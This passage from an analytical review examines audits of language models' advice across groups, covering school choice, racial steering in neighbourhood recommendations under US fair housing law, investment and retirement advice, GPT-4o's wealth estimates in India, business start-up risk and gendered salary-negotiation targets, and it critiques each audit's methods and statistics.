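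Dai and Liu partly built this result into the simulation by giving low-SES parents an 80% chance of wanting a school near home and high-SES parents a 50% chance. Their experiment shows how such wishes could lead to fewer places, but not how common the wishes are in China. It was run only once, with 30 applicants in each group. The gap grew from one applicant to seven, and its 95% interval runs from 10 to 40 percentage points.

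General information hardly helped. Of the 20 online items, about nine were relevant to the typical applicant, who used about two of them. The mentor instead told applicants which of their choices were out of reach, which were safe, and which other options suited their rank. This advice cut the gap from 20 points to 3.

The mentor had no information about the applicant's family, interests or budget, so its advice couldn't vary with class, but it also couldn't take cost into account. Average tuition for the admitted low-SES applicants rose from 6,111 to 7,903 yuan a year, and the share of them in a subject that interested them fell from 92% to 66%. One applicant refused to list the safe options because they were mostly private colleges that the family couldn't afford. An admission does little to reduce inequality if the student can't afford to accept it, and the simulation ends before students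 have to pay.

Some evidence from real applicants suggests that personal information helps. Dai and Liu cite a field experiment in Chile in which learning their own chances of admission made previously unplaced applicants 44% more likely to get a place. They also cite American research in which seeing past admission results made high achievers more likely to aim too low. A mentor that knows past results could therefore help or harm applicants, depending on whether it encourages them to aim higher or choose safer options.

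### How role and information could reverse the result

One simple association could lead a model to rate poor students lower in one study and higher in another. Suppose it has learned that

school record = student's own contribution + help from family

and that family help is worth 0.4 grade points more to a rich student than to a poor one. If the model sees no grades, it will expect the poor student's average to be 0.4 points lower. If it sees that both students have an average of 3.2, it can infer that the poor student contributed 0.4 points more. The association counts against the poor student in the first case and in the student's favour in the second.

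This would explain why low-income students did badly when Adamczyk and colleagues gave only a label, and why the models responded more sympathetically to working-class students when the prompt included average grades. It would also fit the admissions study, where every file included grades and test scores. A model could produce the same pattern without this calculation by imitating American writing about admissions, which often praises applicants who did well despite hardship.

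Grades don't fully determine a model's response, because how it uses them depends on its role. A counsellor forecasts a student's future, and family money does improve a student's prospects. An admissions officer decides who deserves a place. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested a third role, tutoring, and found that income had a significant effect in all four models, with poorer students getting simpler explanations. Low-income rural students at Ivy League universities received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those for their privileged peers, even though a place at such a university is strong evidence of ability. The researchers measured simplicity with formulas based on features such as word and sentence length, so some of the simpler explanations may just have been clearer. But a tutor that tries to be easy to follow could still talk down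 to a poorer student whom an admissions officer would favour.

Scarcity may also affect whom models favour. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026), models played a professor who received requests for papers, data or a CV. They approved every request that came alone. When they could help only one of two people, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while two small open models preferred people from the richer countries of the Global North. An adviser does not have to choose between students, because suggesting Oxford to one takes nothing from another.

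Differences between models can't fully explain the opposite results, because the same version of Mistral 7B appears in both the university recommendations and the admissions study. It suggested much less prestigious universities to students who called themselves low-class when it advised them without seeing their grades, but gave first-generation applicants nearly six times the odds of admission when it acted as an admissions officer and could see grades. The cues also differed, since "low-class" is a blunt label and first-generation status is a recognised reason for special consideration. Giving Mistral the same applicant's file in both roles, with and without grades, would show how much of the reversal comes from the role and how much from seeing the grades.

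## Where to live

Choosing a neighbourhood often means choosing a school, and advice about where to live can also vary with who is asking. Racial steering means directing people towards different neighbourhoods because of their race. An estate agent might show a Black couple homes in mostly Black districts and a white couple with the same budget homes in mostly white ones. Neither couple is refused anything, and both may like the homes they see without ever learning about the others. American housing is still separate and unequal by race (Faber, 2026), and steering helps to keep it that way.

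### Steering and the law

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, and in related services. It now covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mainly means having children in the household. Steering falls under the Act even if the agent means well, because the agent has used race to decide which homes a client hears about. Paired tests suggest that the most blatant discrimination has become much rarer since 1968 but that steering persists.

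Federal fair housing law doesn't list income as a protected characteristic, so it doesn't stop a real estate agent from sending poorer clients to cheaper areas. Some places go further; New York City, for example, also prohibits discrimination based on a lawful source of income, such as a housing voucher.

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group, without a good enough justification. If a chatbot suggests different areas to two buyers whose requests differ only in the word "Black", that looks like disparate treatment. If it sends everyone with a housing voucher to the same few poor districts, in a city where most voucher holders are Black, a complaint would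 more naturally rest on disparate impact.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had regulations on disparate impact since 2013. Under their test, the complainant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect, and the defendant must then justify it. The complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete these regulations and leave the question to the courts. It argued that the regulations treat almost any difference in outcomes as presumed discrimination, and that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. The National Association of Realtors (NAR, 2026) objected that disparate-impact liability is settled law, since the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Act in 2015. In August, HUD extended the plan to its rules for organisations that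 receive federal money, and took comments on the extension until 9 October. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

Deleting the regulations would not overturn the 2015 ruling. It would also leave the ban on disparate treatment in place, so steering by race would still be illegal. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would decide when disparate-impact claims can succeed without the agency's test. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), which campaigns against the change, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing.

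How this applies to a general-purpose chatbot is largely untested. Estate agents need a licence and have duties under the Act, but Samad and colleagues point out that nothing similar exists for a language model that does part of an agent's job.

### The first audit of GPT-4

In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent 168,000 requests to GPT-4 about renting or buying a home in the ten largest US cities where racial and ethnic minorities together form a majority. They varied the homeseeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered Black and white homeseekers towards neighbourhoods where their own race predominated, particularly in the more segregated cities, and minority homeseekers towards areas with less opportunity.

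People of Color in Tech (2024) gives an example from what seems to be an earlier, much smaller version of the study. GPT-4 suggested mostly Black, lower-income neighbourhoods for a Black woman moving to New York City, and wealthier, mostly white ones for white people.

Liu and colleagues also found that the recommendations for a person of no stated race resembled those for a white person, a pattern they call default whiteness. A Black user who has not mentioned race might therefore get the same list as a white user, then lose part of it after mentioning race.

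The result for vouchers bears most directly on income. A Section 8 voucher is a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income household's rent. GPT-4 often directed voucher holders to areas with less opportunity. This may be partly realistic, because the subsidy covers rent only up to a limit and many landlords reject voucher holders. Landlords in some neighbourhoods also advertise specifically to voucher holders, which could teach a model to associate vouchers with those places. But a voucher can also help a family move to an area it could not otherwise afford, and a family that hears only about the poorest districts may never use it that way.

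GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Seven models in four cities

Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2025) extended the test to seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Grok 2. All date from 2024 or early 2025, although the researchers were still generating data in December 2025. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers also switched off internet access, so the results may not hold for chatbots that search the web.

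Each request told the model to act as an estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to someone moving from another state. It described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out. The researchers used three levels of detail:

- The bare request gave only the city and, except in the control, the buyer's race.
- The second version added one of four preferences. One family wanted three bedrooms, a garage and a yard for two children and a dog. Another buyer cared about staying within budget and a commute of at most 30 minutes. A third wanted a quiet area with good schools, safety and community, and a fourth wanted nightlife and walkable streets.
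- The third version also told the model to infer two to four of the buyer's priorities and base its suggestions on them.

Each model answered every combination 20 times, which gave 180 answers for each city and type of buyer (20 to the bare request and 80 to each of the two longer versions). Across seven models, four cities and four types of buyer, the total was 20,160 answers.

For each ZIP code z and each race r, the researchers calculated the probability of recommendation:

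PoR(z, r) = suggestions of z to buyers of race r ÷ all suggestions to those buyers

Each ZIP code's probability is its share of the 100 suggestions (20 runs with five suggestions each), so a ZIP code that appears in 16 of the runs has a probability of 0.16. Spearman's rank correlation then measures the association between this probability and the share of residents who belong to the buyer's own group. A positive correlation for Black buyers means that the model tended to suggest ZIP codes with a larger share of Black residents more often.

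The table counts the models with a significant correlation in each city. The three figures in each cell are for the bare request, the request with a preference, and the request that also asked for inferred priorities. The correlation pointed towards the buyer's own group except in cells marked "away".

| City | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 and 1 away / 2 |
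| Houston | 1 / 2 away / 0 | 1 away / 3 away / 3 away | 1 / 4 / 3 |
| Los Angeles | 3 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 3 |
| New York | 1 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 away / 1 away | 1 / 3 / 2 |

With the bare request, the correlation was statistically significant for 18 of the 84 combinations of model, city and race, compared with about four expected by chance. In all but one of the 18, the recommendations tended towards areas with more residents of the buyer's own group. The strongest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral's recommendations to Black buyers in Los Angeles.

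Results were most consistent for white buyers, and the only correlation away from white areas was Mistral's in Chicago, at −0.62. Results were least stable for Hispanic buyers. In New York, Grok's correlation went from 0.40 with the bare request to −0.41 when the request included a preference. Houston was the exception for Black buyers. Two models directed them away from Black areas when the request included a preference, and none had a significant correlation after inferring priorities.

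Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification in Houston may have weakened the link between neighbourhood and race there, while Chicago's boundaries are more entrenched. Four cities are too few to test this, but the differences show that an audit of one city can give a misleading picture of another.

The researchers also asked what the recommended areas offer. Their opportunity index adds up seven census measures, each expressed as the number of standard deviations from the average:

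index = z(income) + z(rent) + z(home ownership) − z(poverty) − z(unemployment) − z(public assistance) − z(single motherhood)

The index runs from −11.6 to 8.55 in Chicago and from −17.4 to 9.97 in Los Angeles. It describes how well off the residents are, which is only a rough guide to what a newcomer would gain. For example, high rent counts as an advantage, though it is not much of an advantage to a family that has to pay it.

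Chicago also provides the clearest evidence of steering. When buyers were families who wanted good schools, parks and safety, GPT-4o and Claude guided Black buyers to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on the index. They guided Hispanic buyers, white buyers and buyers of no stated race with the same priorities mostly to ZIP codes on the North Side, where scores were generally positive.

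This comparison is more informative than the correlations, which seem to leave out most of each city. A correlation of 0.90 with Mistral's published p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of only about eight ZIP codes, presumably those that the model suggested, in a city with roughly a hundred. A model that suggested only heavily Black areas to Black buyers could have a correlation near zero, because the calculation would omit the areas it never suggested.

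The other weakness is that each correlation describes one group of buyers on its own. Suppose a model sends everyone who asks for good schools to the same white suburbs. Its correlation would be positive for white buyers and negative for Hispanic ones, even though race made no difference to the advice. Samad and colleagues' charts include the buyer of no stated race, but the counts in the table do not subtract that buyer's results. A better measure would start from

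gap(z) = PoR(z, Black) − PoR(z, no race stated)

and correlate the gap with the share of Black residents across all of the city's ZIP codes.

### Why preferences seemed to increase steering

Adding a preference raised the number of significant correlations from 18 to 25. Samad and colleagues attribute this to the model's "interpretive license", its latitude in interpreting a request for a particular buyer. A model may have a guardrail against matching race to place directly, but it still has to turn "a strong sense of community" into a list of ZIP codes, and the buyer's race can influence which communities it picks. The example of the Chicago family fits this explanation well.

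The increase in the number of correlations is weaker evidence for it. The number pointing towards the buyer's own group stayed at 17, while the number pointing away rose from one to eight, mostly for Hispanic buyers. For white buyers, correlations towards white areas rose from six to ten. Both changes would occur if the preferences moved suggestions for all buyers towards whiter areas. In Houston, models that had inferred the buyer's priorities did steer Black and Hispanic buyers towards mostly white ZIP codes.

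The requests with a preference also had four times as many runs and could add more ZIP codes to the calculation, so weaker correlations could reach significance. Llama's correlation of 0.27 for white buyers in New York was significant with a preference, while no correlation below 0.37 was significant with the bare request.

The housing result probably does not conflict with the school counselling result, in which adding grades and attendance made the models treat groups more alike. A grade average replaces something the model would otherwise have inferred, whereas a wish for safety gives it something new to interpret. In support of this, the models tended not to steer the buyer who mentioned a budget and a maximum commute, except in Houston.

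Even that request left out the size of the budget, and none of the others mentioned money. Some of the racial difference may therefore come from an assumption that Black buyers have lower incomes. Researchers could test this by giving every buyer the same price limit and deposit.

### Remedies in the prompt

Samad and colleagues had the model work out the buyer's priorities first, hoping to tie its suggestions to needs rather than race, but the results were mixed. For Black buyers, Claude's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. No significant correlation remained for Hispanic buyers in Chicago, but three models still pointed them away from Hispanic areas in Houston. For white buyers, the correlations rose in some cities and fell in others.

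The remedy may partly undermine itself because the model was instructed to infer priorities from its "career experience" while the buyer's race was still in the prompt. This encouraged the model to guess what a Black or Hispanic buyer would want.

A more direct instruction worked better for mortgages. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) found that language models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often than white applicants with identical applications. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Samad and colleagues did not try such an instruction, so it might also work for housing. But it is harder to follow there, because a model choosing five ZIP codes from a hundred has no single right answer, whereas an unbiased lender can simply give identical applications the same answer.

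### Choosing from a list of flats

Housing websites can give a model a list of actual homes instead of asking it to name areas from memory. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, all much newer than the models in the other audits. Lo invented 150 renters in New York City, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the models chose five flats from 120 real listings. Of these listings, 40 met all the requirements and 80 narrowly failed one.

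The models rarely broke a stated requirement. The cheaper GPT-5.6 model did so in 1.8% of its recommendations, where random choices would have done so in 66.6%. It was much worse at finding the best flats. Lo calls flat A strictly dominated if the list contains a flat B with

rent(B) ≤ rent(A), commute(B) ≤ commute(A), bedrooms(B) ≥ bedrooms(A)

and B is strictly better on at least one of the three. By this standard, 39% of the recommended flats were dominated. The better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. Some dominated flats may have been larger or nicer in ways that the comparison ignores, but that is no excuse when the renter cares most about rent.

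Lo also tested that case. Changing one sentence so that the renter put rent ahead of commuting lowered the median recommended rent by $646 a month, so the model had clearly taken the preference into account. Its choices still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable flats on the list. Spelling out the order of priorities made no practical difference, but the length of the list did. When every flat on the list was suitable, the cheapest one appeared in 94% of answers with ten flats and 54% with eighty.

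Asking the model to restate each requirement and check every flat against it did not help, and 39.1% of its recommendations were still dominated. When ordinary software removed the unsuitable flats first, the figure fell only to 34.8%, although a website could then find the cheapest suitable flat every time by sorting the listings by price.

Lo also varied who was asking by signing the request with a name typical of white or Black Americans, or by mentioning a city housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In the other, Claude chose slightly cheaper flats for voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons of the surrounding neighbourhoods, including their income and racial make-up, showed no significant differences.

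This does not refute the earlier audits. A model given the rent and commute of every flat has less need to rely on its associations with a group. Lo also used names instead of stating the renter's race, and names are a weak cue. GPT-5.2 often failed to connect them with race in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues. The voucher was stated explicitly, so its result is harder to dismiss. But the test could reliably detect only rent differences of about $350 a month or more, and the listings came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the market, where few voucher holders look.

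Even a model that treats everyone alike can cost poorer renters a larger share of their income. An extra $606 a month is 6% of a monthly income of $10,000 and 15% of one of $4,000. The loss may be smaller in dollars among cheaper flats, but Lo's data cannot show whether it is.

### Buying or renting

In all three audits, the person has already decided whether to buy or rent. Liu and colleagues included requests about buying and about renting, but both asked where the person should live. None of the audits tests whether a model advises some groups to buy and others to keep renting, and such an audit may not exist yet.

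Whether buying makes sense depends heavily on how long the person will stay. Buying has large one-off costs, and the time needed to recover them is

months to break even = one-off costs ÷ monthly advantage of owning

In an invented example, a buyer pays $24,000 in fees and taxes and gains $400 a month over renting, so buying takes five years to break even. A model that assumed a low-income buyer would move or lose their job within three years would recommend renting, and its arithmetic would be correct. An audit would therefore have to state the buyer's savings, job security and expected length of stay, and vary only the buyer's race or parents' occupations. A second version that left out the length of stay would show whether the model assumes that some groups will move sooner.

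## Business, money and pay

People ask chatbots for advice on pay and investing, both of which affect how large a deposit they can save for a home. The research on investment advice is especially useful because one team separated the effect of what people write from the effect of the gender or race they state.

### What people write and what the model adds

For *AI Financial Advice*, Taha Choukhmane and three colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write to a chatbot in their own words. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend in the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer investments. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and about a third included a dollar amount.

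Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep cash, such as certificates of deposit. Even a model that ignored gender would therefore give men and women different advice on average. Any difference in how a model answers men and women who ask the same question would be in addition to this.

To separate the two, let Y(a, s) be the average share of savings that the model recommends putting into stocks when the writer's gender is a and the stated gender is s. The whole gap then splits into two parts:

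Y(woman, woman) − Y(man, man) = [Y(woman, man) − Y(man, man)] + [Y(woman, woman) − Y(woman, man)]

The first bracket is the demand-side part because the writer changes while the stated gender stays the same. The second is the supply-side part because only the stated gender changes. Both contain Y(woman, man), the advice given in reply to a request written by a woman but presented as a man's. Real users rarely send such requests, so the researchers had to create them.

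They took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of each at random. They then fitted the equation

Y = β_D × (a woman wrote it) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + average for similar people + chance variation

where similar people are those in the same band of age, income and employment status. Because the label was random, it had no connection with the content of the request, and β_S measures its effect alone. The equation assumes that the label changes the advice by the same amount whether a man or a woman wrote the request.

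The table shows GPT-5.2's results for diversified stock funds, which own shares in many companies. The model recommended how much to change the share of savings held in these funds in a single year, and each figure is the difference between its recommendations, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the request | Effect of the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
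| Black people compared with white people | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian people compared with white people | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About two-thirds of the gender gap therefore came from what people wrote and the rest from the label, though given the standard errors, the label's share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. For riskier holdings, such as individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency, the whole gender gap came from what people wrote.

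Race labels had essentially no effect. The 95% interval for "I am Black" runs from about −0.3 to 0.4 points. The estimate for "I am Asian" is less conclusive, because its interval extends to about −0.5, nearly the size of the gender effect. The researchers suggest that developers may guard more carefully against different treatment by race than by gender. Such safeguards would catch an explicit statement like "I am Black", but a name or a dialect might have a different effect, since Tonneau and colleagues got contradictory results from different cues.

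Differences in advice can be a problem even when they come from what people ask about. A woman who writes about debt because she has a lot of it should get advice about debt. But if she leaves out stocks because nobody has ever explained them to her, a good adviser would bring them up, since an answer that keeps to her topics would teach her nothing about them.

The researchers did not test labels for income or class, but they found that when a request mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of the person's income and putting about 1 point less into stocks, even when income and wealth were the same. That is reasonable advice for someone who is behind on the rent, although they would save more slowly for a deposit or a pension.

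### How the differences add up over a lifetime

A gap of 1.5 percentage points is much too small for one user to notice. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the stock share it recommended typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. But chance variation tends to cancel out over the years, while a gender gap stays in the same direction.

To see how much this could matter, they simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, when all of them had no savings. For each year of a person's life, the simulation went through the same steps:

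1. It picked a request by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words.
3. A smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each kind of investment.
4. Random draws determined the person's pay, any job loss and the returns on their investments.

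In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 asks how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. The advice amounts to saving $17,845 that year, with $12,445 of it in diversified stocks.

The researchers ran the simulation once with only men's requests and once with only women's, using the same random draws for pay and returns. With women's requests, average wealth at age 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower. The amounts saved were nearly identical, but the average share in stocks was 2.94 percentage points lower.

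A rough calculation shows how so small a gap can have this effect. Suppose that stocks earn 6 percentage points a year more than bonds, and that the typical dollar has been invested for 20 years by the age of 60. The loss is then about

0.0294 × 0.06 × 20 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%, which is close to the simulated figure.

The researchers warn against applying the earlier split to the $60,000 and attributing a third of it to the model's response to gender. The lifetime simulation used the requests as people wrote them, and most did not state a gender. The supply-side part of the split comes from labels that the researchers added. That part may be more relevant to chatbots that remember a user's gender from earlier conversations.

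The gap between people who had and had not recently used AI for financial advice was larger than the gender gap. Requests by those who had not led to $100,000 (5.7%) less wealth at 60, mostly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less. Requests by people who got at least one of five finance questions wrong led to $46,000 (4.1%) less than requests by people who got all five right. Financial knowledge tends to be lower among people with less education and income, so this last gap is probably better evidence about class than the gender gap is.

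All of these gaps are small compared with how much the advice would change most people's finances. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average respondent held about 30% of their savings in stocks. The simulated people held about 65%, and nearly all of them had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. A woman who followed the advice would probably end up much better off than if she hadn't, though slightly behind a man who did the same. But the simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, every year, which few people would do.

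### Tests with invented investors

Other researchers have written the requests themselves, which gives them more control but less realism. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, gave 33 models from five companies the same request, changing only "man" to "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds. The gap appeared across companies and in both older and newer models. It narrowed, but did not close, when the request included more detail about the investor.

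The gap can disappear in some models when the profile is very detailed. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 1,000 invented investors, five times each. Every profile stated the investor's risk tolerance, how long they would invest, and their goal, income, age, gender, ethnicity, marital status and type of employment. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks.

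Risk tolerance and the length of the investment affected the recommendations most. Gender had a detectable effect only on Claude's choices, and ethnicity only on Gemini's, where non-white investors got slightly more cautious recommendations than white investors with the same profile. The limited effect of gender fits the idea that models use it partly to guess an investor's attitude to risk when it isn't given. The form of the answer may also hide small gaps, because a model that would otherwise put 61% of a man's savings and 59% of a woman's into stocks would choose the 60% portfolio for both.

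An occupation can also act as a gender cue. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4 that mentioned a stereotypically male or female profession but no gender. People in the stereotypically female professions got less risky advice in a simpler and more patronising tone, according to a summary by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*. Typically female professions tend to pay less, so some of the caution may have been a response to income rather than gender.

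### Seven chatbots and three households

A study led by the University of Georgia compared ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity and found that their answers differed by race. The researchers used the free versions, all in the same week of August 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Their requests differed only in whether the household was headed by a white man, a white woman or an African American man. No household was headed by an African American woman, so the comparison cannot show how race and gender combine.

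One request came from a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage, who asked how much to keep for emergencies. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds to women and African Americans than to white men, according to *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), an article published by the university. Claude recommended $37,500 to everyone. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that a model may assume a Black man would take longer to find another job. A larger fund would protect him if that happened, but emergency savings usually earn less than stocks.

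An investor's race could make a free chatbot's investment advice more cautious or bolder, depending on the chatbot. For a cautious investor with $300,000, DeepSeek recommended putting 75% into bonds if the investor was an African American man and 30% if the investor was a white man or woman. Meta AI instead recommended the most stocks to the African American man and the most bonds to the white woman.

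Peat reports that all seven chatbots told everyone to withdraw 4% of their retirement savings a year, whereas Quartz reports that two suggested 5% to some households. DeepSeek's 45-point gap in bonds is much larger than the ordinary variation between GPT-5.2's answers. Smaller gaps between single answers could easily be due to chance.

### GPT-4o's guesses about people in India

When a request leaves out the advisee's finances, the model may have to assume something about them. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) records such assumptions in 31,734 answers by GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from invented Indians. Mahajan varied their gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence but never stated how much money they had. Along with its advice, GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and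 after following the advice.

The simplest set has 1,404 answers and leaves out caste and district. There, GPT-4o assumed average starting resources of 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, or 60.1% more for men. After the advice, the averages were 386,900 and 263,600 rupees, or 46.8% more for men.

GPT-4o made up the starting sum and then the improvement behind the second pair of figures, and nobody followed the advice. The total is also odd because it adds one month's income to wealth and savings, and savings may already be part of wealth. The figures show what GPT-4o associated with men and women, but not what any real woman would gain or lose.

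The averages also exaggerate the typical gap. The median man started with 27,000 rupees and the median woman with 25,000. A few very large estimates, mostly for older people, raised the averages. At 70, men's average starting resources were 54% higher than women's. At 18, 25 and 30, women's were slightly higher, by amounts that chance could explain. GPT-4o's estimates seem to imply that men build up far more wealth as they age, rather than that young men start out richer.

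In Mahajan's second set of 23,310 answers, each request named one of 777 districts and everyone was 25. The starting gap fell to 2.5%, and Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives. But there was no clear starting gap at 25 even without the district, so leaving out older people could have produced the whole drop. Isolating the district's effect would require comparing people of the same ages with and without it.

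The district set is more useful for showing what GPT-4o predicted its advice would achieve, because men and women started with almost the same resources. The predicted rise in monthly income was about 9,800 rupees for men and 7,300 for women. These are still guesses, but a difference in starting wealth can't explain the gap.

Caste also made a large difference. India officially classes its historically most disadvantaged communities as Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and most people outside the disadvantaged classes as General. GPT-4o's estimates of total resources after the advice were about 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes than for the General category. It mentioned government schemes in more than 70% of its answers to each of these two groups, and in 34% of those to the General category. Some schemes exist specifically to help disadvantaged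 groups, so this may be good advice. People with no stated caste got estimates close to those for the General category, much as GPT-4 treated homeseekers with no stated race like white ones.

According to a second language model that compared the answers to matching men and women, GPT-4o also pointed men more often towards investment, networking and entrepreneurship, and women towards cautious saving, community support and work from home. In one pair, GPT-4o suggested that the man invest monthly in a mutual fund and that the woman use a deposit account or post office savings scheme.

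This comparison probably overstates the difference. The judging model found bias in more than 90% of the pairs in the first set, and people agreed with it in 97% of the 200 cases they checked. But answers to identical requests also differ, and Mahajan sent each profile only once, so there is no way to tell from the data how often the judging model would have found bias in two answers to the same man.

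A simple word search gives a more modest result. In the district set, 43% of the answers to men and 34% of those to women mentioned risky investments such as stocks. In the first set, the shares were 53% and 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is several generations old, so the test needs repeating before any of this is applied to current models.

### Whether to start a business

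No published audit seems to test whether models' encouragement to start a business varies with a person's income, gender or race. Mahajan's result on entrepreneurship is about the closest evidence, but it is limited because the requests were for general financial advice, and starting a business was only one of many suggestions.

Some of Mahajan's examples point the other way. GPT-4o suggested a loan for starting a very small business to a woman, and a public employment scheme to a man with a matching profile. It also suggested organic farming or handicrafts to a rural woman. Gender may therefore have affected the kind of business it suggested more than whether it suggested one. That would still matter, because a handicraft business run from home usually has less room to grow than a firm that hires people.

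Research on real businesses gives little reason to discourage women from starting one. *Entrepreneurial Entry and Business Success* (2026), which is not about AI, reports that women were much less likely than men to own a business, but that male and female founders were almost equally successful. The women who founded businesses may have been unusually determined or well prepared, so the result does not show how other women would have done. But women's lower rate of business ownership is not itself evidence that they do worse, so a model's association of founders with men would be a poor reason to discourage them.

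Wealth is different, because it changes how much a failure would hurt. Take an invented business that costs $30,000 to start and has an even chance of failing completely or being worth $75,000. On average it gains $7,500. Economists often model people's dislike of large losses by comparing the logarithms of their wealth instead of the dollar amounts. For someone with $300,000, the expected change is

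½ × ln(270/300) + ½ × ln(345/300) ≈ +0.02

and for someone with $35,000 it is

½ × ln(5/35) + ½ × ln(80/35) ≈ −0.56

By this measure, the first person should start the business and the second should not. A chatbot that gave this advice would be right about the risk, but it would also help keep business ownership among people who already have money. It could do better by telling the second person how to test the idea with $3,000 first, or where to find a partner or a grant.

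A direct audit could give the advisees the same finances, as an audit of home-buying advice would, and the same experience and business plan. It should record whether the model recommends going ahead, how large a business it suggests and how much it advises borrowing.

### Salaries and other terms of a job

Born and colleagues used 86,000 requests to test the salary advice that language models give people negotiating job offers. In the 6,000 requests that stated the candidate's gender, salary targets for men were on average $2,408 higher than for women with the same job, age and qualifications. The other 80,000 implied gender through names and pronouns, and were split equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

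Claude's gap is far larger than the few hundred dollars that Kearney and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues found when users' earlier conversations were the only cue. Two likely reasons are that a name is a clearer cue to gender, and that a negotiating target depends on how boldly the candidate should bargain as well as on what the job pays, so stereotypes can affect it more. Women can also face a backlash for bargaining hard, so a lower target is not always bad advice, but if a model lowers the target for this reason, its answer should include that explanation.

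A higher target leads to higher pay only if the employer agrees. If the employer granted the whole difference and then gave both employees raises of 3% a year, the gap would add up to about $18,000 over ten years with Llama's advice and $182,000 with Claude's. Real effects would probably be much smaller. Born and colleagues measured only the advice, not whether anyone follows it.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The table gives some of the largest differences. An odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the item higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

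| Item to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Help with relocation | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

For example, if parental leave were among the top ten items in 30% of the rankings for men, and the odds ratio of 2.26 held at that point in the list, it would be among the top ten in about 49% of the rankings for women. The open-ended answers showed a similar pattern, with 80% of mentions of childcare support appearing in advice to women and 61% of mentions of stock options appearing in advice to men.

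This advice is reasonable, and many women would welcome it, but the requests did not mention children. A candidate can usually negotiate only a few points, so a woman who asks to work from home may not ask for company shares, which could be worth more than several years of raises. A father who never hears about parental leave may also lose out.

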